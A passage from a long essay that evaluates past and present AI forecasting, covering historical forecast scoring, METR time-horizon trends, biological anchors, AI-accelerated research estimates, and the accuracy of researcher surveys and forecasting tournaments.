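About 80 per cent of the forecasts in computers and communication were right, against 50 per cent or less in each of the other eight fields. The figure for computing is close to the minimum confidence of 83 per cent, so Kahn and Wiener may have been only slightly overconfident about computers. Albright wondered whether Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of components on a chip, had made the field more predictable. *the future is not what it used to be* (Kay 1998) also looked back at the Hudson Institute's forecasts, and argued that anyone who had extended the trends of 1966 would have overestimated change in materials, transport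 and medicine, and underestimated it only in electronics.

The early AI timelines therefore can't be excused by saying that computing was unpredictable. Kahn and Wiener were mostly right about computers in the same decade that Simon and Minsky were badly wrong about what programs would be able to do. But the computing forecasts that scored best were about existing machines becoming cheaper and more widely used, which didn't require a new theory of intelligence.

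Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon*, report that Fye and colleagues scored technology forecasts in 2013. A forecast succeeded if its error was no more than 30 per cent of the time forecast (a delay ratio between 0.7 and 1.3). About 38 per cent of forecasts for the next ten years succeeded, but only 14 per cent of those for 11 years or more. The longer forecasts failed more often even though the rule allowed them a wider window, which for a 20-year forecast ran from 14 to 26 years.

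By this rule, four of the ten forecasts that RAND's automation panel made in 1964 were successes. The famous individual forecasts by Turing, Simon, Minsky and Good did worse. Only the delay ratio for Turing's imitation game could fall within the limits, and only if the 2014 chatbot contest counts. RAND's ten items are too few to prove that panels forecast better than prominent individuals, but the difference is large.

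Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, warned against relying much on comparisons like these. He looked for good studies of forecasts made ten or more years ahead and concluded that it was difficult to learn much of value from them. Many old forecasts are too vague to score, such as the RAND experts' prediction about "reliable" weather forecasts. Others are precise, but nobody kept the statistics needed to check them. Forecasters rarely stated their confidence and often had little incentive to be accurate, because nobody planned to check.

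He also worried that a success rate means little without a comparison, since a forecaster can be right every time by predicting only obvious things. Nobody asked a sample of educated people in 1967 about Kahn and Wiener's 100 innovations, so it is impossible to say whether 45 per cent was better than an ordinary reader would have managed. Even where one group clearly beat another, the studies were seldom designed to show why, or whether the result would hold for other kinds of questions.

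Open Philanthropy commissioned a follow-up to the work by Fye and colleagues, and the follow-up's problems show how much results can depend on scoring. The scorers treated every forecast as a claim about when something would first happen. A 1975 forecast described the antennas that deep-space stations would have in 1985. The scorers marked it wrong by 13 years because the stations already had those antennas in 1972. They also assigned a timing error of zero to some forecasts that something would not happen, although such forecasts cannot be early or late.

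One of the few long-range studies to avoid most of these faults is about world politics. In 1988 and 1997 Philip Tetlock asked small groups of specialists and non-specialists for the probability that various countries would openly become nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked about changes to national borders. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scored the answers after the last deadlines passed in 2022.

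Specialists in nuclear proliferation had an average Brier score of 0.034, against 0.057 for non-specialists. A forecaster who always gave the overall frequency of such events would have scored about 0.08, so both groups had some skill and the specialists had considerably more. On borders, specialists scored 0.097 and non-specialists 0.092, a difference that could be due to chance. Accuracy fell with time on both subjects, but about two and a half times as fast on borders. The exact scores deserve little weight, because only 13 people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and they could not choose a probability between zero and 10 per cent.

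Still, expertise helped on one subject and not on the other, even among people answering similar questions over the same period. AI timelines could resemble either subject. Armstrong and Sotala's collection could not have shown which, even if its expertise column had been correct, because most of its forecasters never stated a probability and most of their predicted dates were still in the future.

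## Which reasoning failed, and whether today's forecasters share it

In autumn 2026, several of the best-known forecasters expect AI to take over most AI research within about two years. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), released in September, sets a target of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher that works under human supervision. Cotra (2026) reports in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic wrote in its share-offering filing that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its progress.

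The AI Futures Project, the group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, is bolder. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. By this they mean, roughly, AI good enough that a company would rather have AI researchers alone than the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Of these milestones, this is the closest to human-level AI, but it is higher in one respect because they define it as beating top experts at virtually every task.

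Three months earlier, the group had published full ranges for an easier milestone, when a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The dates come from *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026).

| Forecaster | 10 per cent chance by | 50 per cent chance by | 90 per cent chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
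| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Simon and Minsky gave nothing like this. The ranges are wide, and anyone can eventually score them.

Researchers in general have been less convinced. In March 2025, 76 per cent of 475 AI researchers told the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce human-level AI (Voss, 2026, *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*). That question did not ask when human-level AI would arrive, and the answers are now twenty months old. A 2014 survey of the hundred most-cited living AI scientists did ask for dates. The typical respondent gave 2024 for a 10 per cent chance of a machine that could do most human professions, 2050 for a 50 per cent chance and 2070 for a 90 per cent chance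 (Muehlhauser, 2015, *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?*).

### Extrapolating the length of tasks

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures the trend that many current forecasts start from. Its *time horizon* rates a model by the length of the tasks it can complete, where length means the time a skilled person would need. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure. METR pays specialists in software, machine learning and security to do the tasks, and averages their successful times. It then runs an AI agent six times on each task and fits an S-shaped curve to the results:

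P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*b*(log *h* − log *t*)))

Here *t* is the time a person takes on the task, *b* sets how steep the curve is, and *h* is the horizon, the task length at which the agent has a 50 per cent chance of success. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, and agents are typically several times faster. An agent's chance of success also varies among tasks of the same length. One GPT-5 agent with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

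*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper, found that the horizon had been doubling about every seven months. Growth has since sped up. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months.

To turn this trend into a timeline, a forecaster has to choose a task length that would count as success. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). A working year is about 2,000 hours, or 167 times as long (2,000 ÷ 12), so reaching it would take about 7.4 doublings. The table shows the same calculation for other targets.

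| Target | Doubling every four months | Doubling every seven months |
|---|---|---|
| A working month (167 hours) | 2027 | 2028 |
| A working year (2,000 hours) | 2028 | 2030 |
| A forty-year career (80,000 hours) | 2030 | 2033 |

Nobody knows which row is right. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead call this a huge weakness and say it is unclear whether any finite horizon corresponds to full automation of coding. They also note that people disagree strongly about whether the horizon will grow faster than exponentially.

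The measurements are also uncertain, but this has a modest effect on forecast dates. The 95 per cent range for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and METR warned in May 2026 that figures above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting a single modelling mistake cut recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis allowing for errors in the human times. A plausible systematic error moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10 per cent. At four months per doubling, a factor of 2.3 shifts the forecast date by about five months.

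A harder problem is that equal increases in the time a task takes people don't always mean equal increases in difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than the next tenfold gain, from 30 minutes to 5 hours. At other task lengths, difficulty rose with human time at close to the rate METR assumes, so the finding casts more doubt on part of the historical trend than on the recent part.

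### Starting from the brain

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, built a more careful version of Moravec's method, which compared the price of computing with the needs of a brain. Her model, called *biological anchors*, estimates how much computation a developer would need to train a transformative AI system and when somebody could afford that much.

Cotra's forecast starts from a guess that the brain does the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds, so learning as efficiently as a person would take 10¹⁵ × 10⁹ = 10²⁴ operations. Her highest estimate, about 10⁴¹ operations, is for all the computation in the nervous systems of our evolutionary ancestors. The estimates in between, which she also calls anchors, are based on how much training a neural network of roughly the brain's size would need. Cotra gave each anchor a probability, and her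 median date was around 2050.

That date depends heavily on how quickly better methods reduce the computation needed. Suppose that in 2020 the requirement was a billion times the largest affordable training run, a gap of about 30 doublings. Each year, cheaper chips and bigger budgets double the computation a developer can afford. If better methods also halve the requirement every two and a half years, the gap shrinks by 1.4 doublings a year and closes in about 2041. If they halve it every nine months, the gap shrinks by 2.3 doublings a year and closes in about 2033.

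The model seems to have gone wrong in the rate of algorithmic progress it assumed. In a 2026 discussion of the model on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander judged that this rate was far too low and that nearly everything else was roughly correct. Only one study of the rate existed when Cotra was working, and she rounded its figure down. Her median date, 2050, is still ahead, so it has not failed. But the low rate pushed her date later, while the errors of the 1960s pushed forecasts earlier.

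Muehlhauser gave the approach very little weight in 2015 because estimates of the brain's computing power differed by many orders of magnitude, and most of the AI scientists he had spoken to thought software would be the main obstacle. They probably already had what he called "the computing power of a honeybee's brain", but they had no idea how to build a robot that could live like a bee.

### AI that speeds up AI research

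The most recent forecasts depend on a feedback loop in which AI helps to build better AI, which then helps even more. There was little direct evidence of the loop's strength until this autumn. METR's staff then spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the figures.

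Cotra, who now works at METR but did not work on the assessment, reasoned from there to the effect on individual researchers. Capabilities grow through larger training runs and through better methods. If AI speeds up only the better methods, they have to improve more than twice as fast to double overall progress. Suppose they normally supply a share *s* of the growth. Their new speed *g* must then satisfy

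(1 − *s*) + *s* × *g* = 2, so *g* = 1 + 1 ÷ *s*

With *s* at a half, *g* is 3. With *s* at two-thirds, it is 2.5.

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumed that labour and experiments matter about equally, in the sense that progress on methods grows with the square root of each. Making methods improve three times as fast with the same computing power then takes 3² = 9 times as much research labour. Allowing for uncertainty, she got a range of roughly 4 to 9, then raised it to about 10 because ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Anthropic staff informally reported a speed-up of about 12.

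If that multiplier keeps growing, the simplest extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year, but the starting figure is uncertain. METR's estimate of the acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers, and different ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. With *s* at a half, using 1.4 instead of 2 in Cotra's equations lowers the speed-up in methods from 3 to 1.8 and in labour from 9 to 3.2.

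Lifland and colleagues took METR's report to imply that AI had made progress 1.7 times as fast. In August, even their most aggressive forecast had given such a speed-up by November less than a 4 per cent chance. They moved their dates earlier and looked for what was wrong with their model, but reached no firm conclusion. Their simpler extrapolations now give dates between July 2027 and mid-2028, while the full model, adjusted to match METR's estimate, gives February 2027. The agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of the methods use the same few months of data, much of it from Anthropic.

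### A first success taken as the first step

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, made the best-known recent case that the field keeps repeating its errors. In *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021), she blamed the field's cycles of optimism and disappointment partly on four fallacies. People treat success on a narrow task as progress towards general intelligence. They assume that what is hard for people will be hard for machines. They name programs and tests after human abilities, then assume the programs have those abilities. And they assume that intelligence is all in the brain, with no important role for the body.

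Hubert Dreyfus called the first of these the *first-step fallacy*. Léon Dostert committed it in 1954, when he forecast practical translation within five years based on a program with six grammar rules. Mitchell's modern examples included the reception of GPT-3, a 2020 language model that some people saw as a step towards general intelligence.

Later progress has weakened that example. Larger models built on similar lines, with much more training, went on to converse, translate, write software and prove theorems. The first step did lead a long way, at least in work with words and symbols. Six years of continued improvement in the same kind of system make the inference harder to call a fallacy.

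Today's forecasters also have a better argument than Dostert, who extrapolated from one demonstration. The time-horizon trend is based on dozens of models released since 2019 and measured on a common scale. Muehlhauser cited a 2012 review of technology forecasts, which suggested that trend analysis is usually more accurate than expert judgement. In the discussion on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander pointed to Moore's law and the spread of solar panels as trends that forecasters were right to extend.

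But a trend helps only if it measures progress towards the right thing. The man in Dreyfus's analogy, who climbs a tree to get to the moon, could plot his height each minute and get a straight line. Gregory Lewis makes a more precise version of this objection in *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*. He argues that a higher score on a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks, is evidence that one model is better than another, but doesn't show how much better. A small gain in score might reflect a huge gain in ability, or almost none. If he is right, the chart doesn't show how fast ability is improving, and extending the line means little.

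METR's measure is attractive mainly because hours of human work are a more meaningful unit than test scores, though Fithian's result shows that even hours are an uneven scale. The time horizon is good evidence that models will soon do longer tasks of the kinds METR tests, but the early evidence is mixed on whether that ability will carry over to the rest of intellectual work. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that models also attempted tasks that call for judgement. One was to design new tests of AI for METR's researchers. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff found none of the resulting tests useful.

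### Hard for people, so the core of intelligence

Many early researchers thought that chess would reveal how intelligence works in general. Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck, whom Muehlhauser quotes, recalled the faith that anyone who understood great chess playing would have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual behavior". Deep Blue later beat the world champion with a method that was of little use for anything else.

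Mitchell's explanation was that people are bad at judging difficulty. Perceiving a room or following a conversation feels easy because evolution and years of practice have made it automatic, while chess and algebra feel hard because they are recent and take deliberate thought. She cited a comparison between Go, which a machine mastered in 2016, and charades, which children can play even though it requires acting, language and a sense of what other people are thinking.

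Advanced mathematics and programming now hold the position chess once did. Anthropic's Claude found much of the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, with a mathematician guiding the approach, yet as of December 2026 no machine can do all the work of a plumber. Mitchell's warning that easy things are hard for machines therefore still holds for the physical world. It holds less well for conversation, which she would have counted among the easy things.

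Unlike Deep Blue, which could only play chess, the models that write proofs also draft letters and explain jokes, because most of their ability comes from training on very broad data. Progress in mathematics is therefore better evidence about other kinds of intellectual work than progress in chess was.

Present-day forecasters also have a different reason for concentrating on AI research. They claim only that automating it would speed up everything else, not that it contains the essence of intelligence. This avoids the old inference but needs an extra assumption, that machines which excel at AI research would soon acquire whatever abilities they still lacked. Lifland and colleagues at least give the automation of all white-collar work its own probability, separate from that of automating AI research.

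Some parts of AI research are easy for AI agents and others are hard. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, describes OpenAI's data on how its agents perform on the company's own research. The agents succeeded on 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed on 75 per cent of complex coding tasks involving inference (running a finished model). An engineer might well have guessed the opposite. Forecasts that treat research ability as a single, smoothly rising level can miss bottlenecks like this.

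### Small worlds that were supposed to grow

Terry Winograd's program for talking about coloured blocks looked like the beginning of general language understanding, but nobody could extend it to a much larger world. According to Haigh in Communications of the ACM, Winograd later said that he had carefully scripted the famous dialogue and that the program was never robust even in its own small domain. Danny Hillis, who arrived at MIT's AI laboratory as a freshman in 1974, found it growing explosively. He told McCorduck that a few years later "the simple demonstrations turned out to be just that".

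Today's benchmarks resemble the small worlds of early AI research. METR designs most of its tasks to be self-contained and clearly specified, so that a program can score them. Real work usually involves other people, partly stated goals and results that nobody can check quickly. METR warns about this difference. It found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when reviewers judged the whole result instead of relying on an automatic test.

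Mitchell's objection to names also applies here. Drew McDermott complained in the 1970s about programmers who labelled a routine "UNDERSTAND" and then forgot that it was only a label. Mitchell saw the same habit in tests of "reading comprehension" that a program could pass by using statistical shortcuts. "Time horizon" is misread in a similar way, since many people think it means how long an AI can work alone. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes how researchers and businesspeople keep reposting the chart, often to suggest that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers.

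OpenAI and Google have now published data on how their agents perform on the companies' own research tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared these results with estimates of the time horizons that METR's trend would imply for particular models. At an 80 per cent success rate, the benchmark horizon was 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. For the most capable models of September 2026, the extrapolated horizon was 26.7 hours, 133 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon of about 12 minutes.

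This is the strongest evidence that an old error may be happening again. If the 33-fold gap stays constant, it would delay the forecasts by only about five doublings (log₂ 33), or about 20 months at the recent rate, so a forecast for 2027 would become one for 2029. The dates would be seriously wrong only if the gap kept widening, which Naam thinks is happening. Between June and October, OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly than expected from the benchmark trend.

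Some of the difference may come from how the figures were produced. Naam's benchmark figures are reconstructed from an index of general ability rather than measured directly on those models, and some of the internal tasks may have been impossible for anyone. The 80 per cent threshold also shortens the internal horizon. Udinmwen reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help, so at a 50 per cent threshold the horizon would be hours, not minutes. Anthropic, whose models supply much of the evidence for rapid acceleration, has not published comparable data.

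Winograd's approach ran into the combinatorial explosion. Language models don't seem to fail so drastically when they move from tests to office work. METR found similar exponential trends in several other fields, at different levels. The models do messy work less reliably, and they have been improving at it, but four months of data from two companies is too little to show how fast.

### Computing power and knowledge

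In 1961 Marvin Minsky thought that an IBM 704 with more memory and the right program might be about as intelligent as a person. Such underestimates of the computing power needed made human-level AI seem mainly a matter of clever programming.

Biological anchors corrected for this error by treating the computing requirement as enormous and uncertain. Mitchell thought the premise of such estimates was wrong. She criticised a report that had judged 10¹⁵ operations a second probably enough to match the brain, arguing that human intelligence also depends on having a body, emotions and a social life. Language models have since done a great deal of intellectual work without a body, although the text they learn from was written by people with bodies. She may still be right about jobs that involve moving around and handling objects.

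Models of AI research could still underestimate how long progress will take. Cotra assumed that labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, so ten times the labour makes methods improve about 3.2 times as fast (√10). If labour counts for only a quarter and experiments for three-quarters, methods improve about 1.8 times as fast (10^0.25). With methods supplying half of all progress, the overall speed-up is 2.1 in the first case and 1.4 in the second. Nobody has measured these weights well, and they matter more as AI supplies more of the labour, because a laboratory can run thousands of AI researchers and still have to wait for experiments to finish.

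Computing power may also become harder to buy. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) said they expected growth in training compute and in the human research workforce to slow. Their dates allow for this, so they are not making Minsky's mistake, but an investment slump could make the slowdown much worse than they assume. Alexander guessed that a funding collapse would cause a delay of only a year or two, because Google or another rich company would buy the bankrupt firms' data centres. One reader objected that without investment in new chip factories, the yearly supply of computing power would stop growing.

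Language models have learned from text most of what Douglas Lenat wanted people to write down for Cyc. They often lack knowledge of a particular workplace, such as which customer complained last month or why the code has an odd exception in it. METR therefore compares its two-hour tasks to two hours of work by a new employee or a freelancer, since an experienced colleague would need less time. Such workplace knowledge is rarely written down, but companies could record much more of it if machines could use it, so it looks like a smaller obstacle than the one that stopped Cyc.

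### After the demonstration

XCON saved Digital Equipment enough money to cover the staff who maintained it, but many other buyers of expert systems had counted on the savings without budgeting for maintenance.

The AI Futures Project's milestones take some account of this, because they depend on what a company would choose to do. No company would give up its human engineers for a brilliant coding system that needed constant supervision. The inputs to the forecasts are less secure. One of the group's methods starts from the *uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. It assumes that the amount above 1 doubles at a steady rate, and calculates when the uplift will reach 20. Kokotajlo used a present uplift of 2 and a doubling time of five months. The amount above 1 must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19 ≈ 4.2 doublings, or 21 months from August 2026, which gives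 May 2028.

Anthropic's staff reported a present uplift factor of 4 in an April survey. A METR study found 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Starting from 4 gives September 2027, and starting from 1.04 gives spring 2030. The dates are less than three years apart because the forecast assumes exponential growth. The forecast is robust to the disagreement about present uplift only if growth continues at the assumed rate from its current level, whatever that is.

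Workers can feel much faster without their employer getting much more done, because someone has to check the code and interpret the results of the extra experiments. OpenAI counts more code and more experiments among its evidence, but adds that the pace of progress "likely won't keep pace with these specific metrics". Its people still set priorities and decide which results to pursue. Coding agents are also expensive. Udinmwen reports that some researchers use up to $23,000 worth of computing a day on them, which no company would pay for an ordinary employee's assistant.

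Revenue is the best evidence against the comparison with expert systems. The forecasters have also started to use AI companies' revenue to estimate when coding will be automated. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) treated income from coding tools as evidence when Kokotajlo moved his median for that milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. Customers who renew a subscription have tried the product on their own work, so revenue is much harder to inflate than a demonstration.

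Language models also differ from expert systems in that every customer gets almost the same product, as with database software. This makes a collapse like that of the late 1980s less likely, at least from the same causes. But revenue measures what people find worth paying for now. Expert systems had paying customers too, most of whom were buying help with a narrow job.

### Forecasters who need money

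In the early 1980s Feigenbaum campaigned for massive public spending on expert systems, warning that Japan would otherwise overtake the United States. He also co-founded three companies in the field.

The closest counterparts today are the AI companies. OpenAI's target of March 2028 attracts investors and staff, and Anthropic described its imminent acceleration in a document for prospective shareholders. These incentives don't make the forecasts wrong, and the forecasts are still informative because company insiders have seen evidence that outsiders haven't.

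Somebody without the same interest needs to be able to check these claims. METR took no payment from Anthropic, although it accepted free use of the models, and its findings supported the company's claim. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help competitors, so readers have to trust METR's judgement on the point that affects the timelines most. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), the November report behind Udinmwen's figures, is easier to believe, since a company trying only to impress investors would be unlikely to publish a 75 per cent failure rate.

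Not all incentives favour early dates. In the Astral Codex Ten discussion, one critic suspected that social pressure had kept the biological-anchors forecast at a respectable-sounding date in the 2050s. Alexander had considered this and come to doubt it, because Cotra had only one study of algorithmic progress to use. The critic replied that her later revision listed about five changes that brought the date forward, and none was simply a faster rate of algorithmic progress. A modeller who wanted an earlier or later date could therefore have adjusted several other parts of the model.

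## How forecasts made since 2016 have turned out

Nearly all of today's forecasts of human-level AI are unresolved, but forecasters have made hundreds of shorter-term predictions since 2016 whose deadlines have passed. Many of these predict a value on a fixed date, such as the best score on a test at the end of 2025. They are easier to score fairly than forecasts of when something will happen, because they resolve on the same day whether progress is fast or slow.

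### Surveys of AI researchers

In 2016 Katja Grace emailed researchers who had published at two leading conferences, and 352 of them estimated when AI would reach 32 milestones. She asked a new group the same questions in the summer of 2022. Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023), compared the median answers with what had happened by then. For the 2016 survey he counted six milestones that came early and six that were late, which suggests no bias in either direction. (The dates in his table actually give eight late ones, but three of those came within about a year of the forecast.)

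The errors did depend on the kind of task. The blog Planned Obsolescence pointed out in 2023 that AI had improved faster than the researchers expected at language and programming, and more slowly at games and robotics. The table shows some examples, including two mathematical outcomes that came after Alexander's article.

| Milestone | 2016 median | 2022 median | Happened | Delay ratio, 2016 survey | Delay ratio, 2022 survey |
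|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker at World Series level | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 | 1.0 | None; already done |
| Write a high-school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Write simple Python programs | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 | 0.5 | None; already done |
| Beat the best people at the video game Angry Birds | 2020 | 2024 | Not by 2023 | At least 1.75 | None |
| Fold laundry as well as the best people | 2021 | 2027 | Not by 2023 | At least 1.3 | None |
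| Match the top students in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2051 | 2027 | 2025 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Prove theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal | 2066 | 2037 | 2026 at the latest | 0.2 or less | 0.3 or less |

The researchers surveyed in 2022 did much worse. Nine milestones came earlier than their median dates and none came later. The researchers had given eight of those nine less than a 10 per cent chance of being reached so soon. They also forecast future dates for some milestones that AI had already reached, including the one for poker. ChatGPT reached five more about three months after the survey, though the median forecasts for them had been four to ten years.

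Alexander suspected that many researchers choose a wait that sounds reasonable for a task's difficulty, whatever the year, which would mean the 2016 group was partly lucky. Someone who always says "about six years" for a moderately hard task would have looked prescient in 2016 but foolish in 2022. In the six years between the two surveys, the typical median date moved back by three years.

Forecasts of human-level AI also changed with the wording of the question and from year to year. In 2016 the median date was 2061 when Grace asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2138 when she asked about every occupation. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers. Their median date for the first question was 13 years earlier than the one researchers had given a year before. They also gave at least an even chance that by 2028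 AI would build a payment-processing website from scratch and fine-tune a language model without help, both of which coding agents can do in 2026.

### Tournaments and panels

A *superforecaster* is someone with an outstanding record in forecasting competitions, usually on politics and economics. In 2021 the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt paid superforecasters to predict the best scores in June 2022 on two difficult tests for language models. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from many professions and academic subjects, they expected 57 per cent, and the best model got 68. On MATH, a set of problems from high-school contests, they expected about 13 per cent and thought anything above 20 extremely unlikely, but the best model got 50. Steinhardt's own forecast for MATH was even lower than theirs.

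Forecasting is difficult partly because scores don't rise in a straight line. Suppose a score goes from 2 to 4 per cent in six months. Someone who expects it to keep gaining the same number of percentage points will forecast 8 per cent a year later, but if it keeps doubling it will reach 16. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, admits he made the mistake of thinking in percentage points until late 2025.

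The forecasting website Metaculus ran a larger competition, with prize money, on 111 questions about AI. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, analysed the 69 that had clearly resolved by June 2023. The forecasts showed no overall bias, but only because forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. When they were too optimistic, they were usually far too optimistic. Outcomes fell below the forecasts' 10th percentile more often than between the 10th percentile and the median. If the forecasts had been well calibrated, outcomes would have fallen between those two points four times as often as below the 10th percentile.

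About 70 per cent of the Metaculus predictions beat a forecast that spread probability evenly over all possible answers, but the predictions' average score was well below that of the site's forecasts on other subjects. Some of the overestimates also mean little for AI. The computing questions, for example, included the world's fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations.

In the summer of 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts for a tournament on threats to humanity. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. The superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, and both groups easily beat educated members of the public. Both underestimated AI progress but overestimated improvements in climate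 technology, so they were not simply cautious about new technology.

Both groups expected the most expensive training run of 2030 to cost roughly $100 million to $180 million, but developers passed the lower figure in 2023.

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has questioned experts, superforecasters and members of the public repeatedly since the summer of 2025. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May. Participants forecast the length of the longest software task that any model would complete with 80 per cent reliability by the end of 2026, as measured by METR. The best result at the time was 1.5 hours. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours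 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

Todd, a panel member, found similar errors on other questions. He forecast that the best score on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard problems with checkable answers, would be 32 per cent at the end of 2026, and most of the panel forecast a lower score. The best score had already reached 40 per cent by the end of 2025, and it reached 94 per cent by September 2026.

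LEAP's long-range questions will be harder to learn from. For its question about human-level AI, panelists forecast whether most of the panel will one day agree that such AI exists, which is different from forecasting whether it will exist. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute had to correct an error in its first report about a question of this kind.

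### One year ahead

Around the start of 2025, 421 people answered a survey by AI Digest, a website that explains AI trends. Most worked in AI or had studied it, usually for five years or less, and half of them expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, compared their median forecasts with the results at the end of the year.

| Question | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
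|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: open-ended machine-learning problems (human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified: fixing bugs in real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple office tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

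When OpenAI announced its o3 model, scores jumped to 24 per cent on FrontierMath and 72 per cent on SWE-Bench Verified, and people who answered late could take that into account. Even so, these forecasts were far more accurate than most others about AI. The FrontierMath result is especially striking because the LEAP panel, answering several months later, gave a lower forecast for a date a year further away.

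AI Digest's audience did well, but those who expected human-level AI by 2030 were no more accurate than the rest. This is some evidence against the idea that the group did well because it expected fast progress and progress was fast. People can be right about next year's benchmark results and still disagree about how much benchmarks matter.

The group also gave probabilities that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median was 60 per cent for cybersecurity, 65 per cent for models acting autonomously, and 30 per cent for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose, so the average Brier score is

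(0.4² + 0.35² + 0.7²) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.26

Answering 50 per cent every time would have scored 0.25. Three questions are too few to judge anyone by, but the largest error was again an underestimate, this time of how much a model could help people without expert training.

The State of AI Report, an annual industry review, has graded its own one-year forecasts since 2018. It counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. It chose its own questions and gave no probabilities, so the 48 per cent success rate doesn't show whether the forecasts were overconfident.

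### Mathematics

The largest recent errors were about mathematics. AI Impacts surveyed researchers again in December 2024 and describes the survey in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to Todd, the median forecast was that AI would solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. An American institute offered $1 million for each of these seven problems in 2000.

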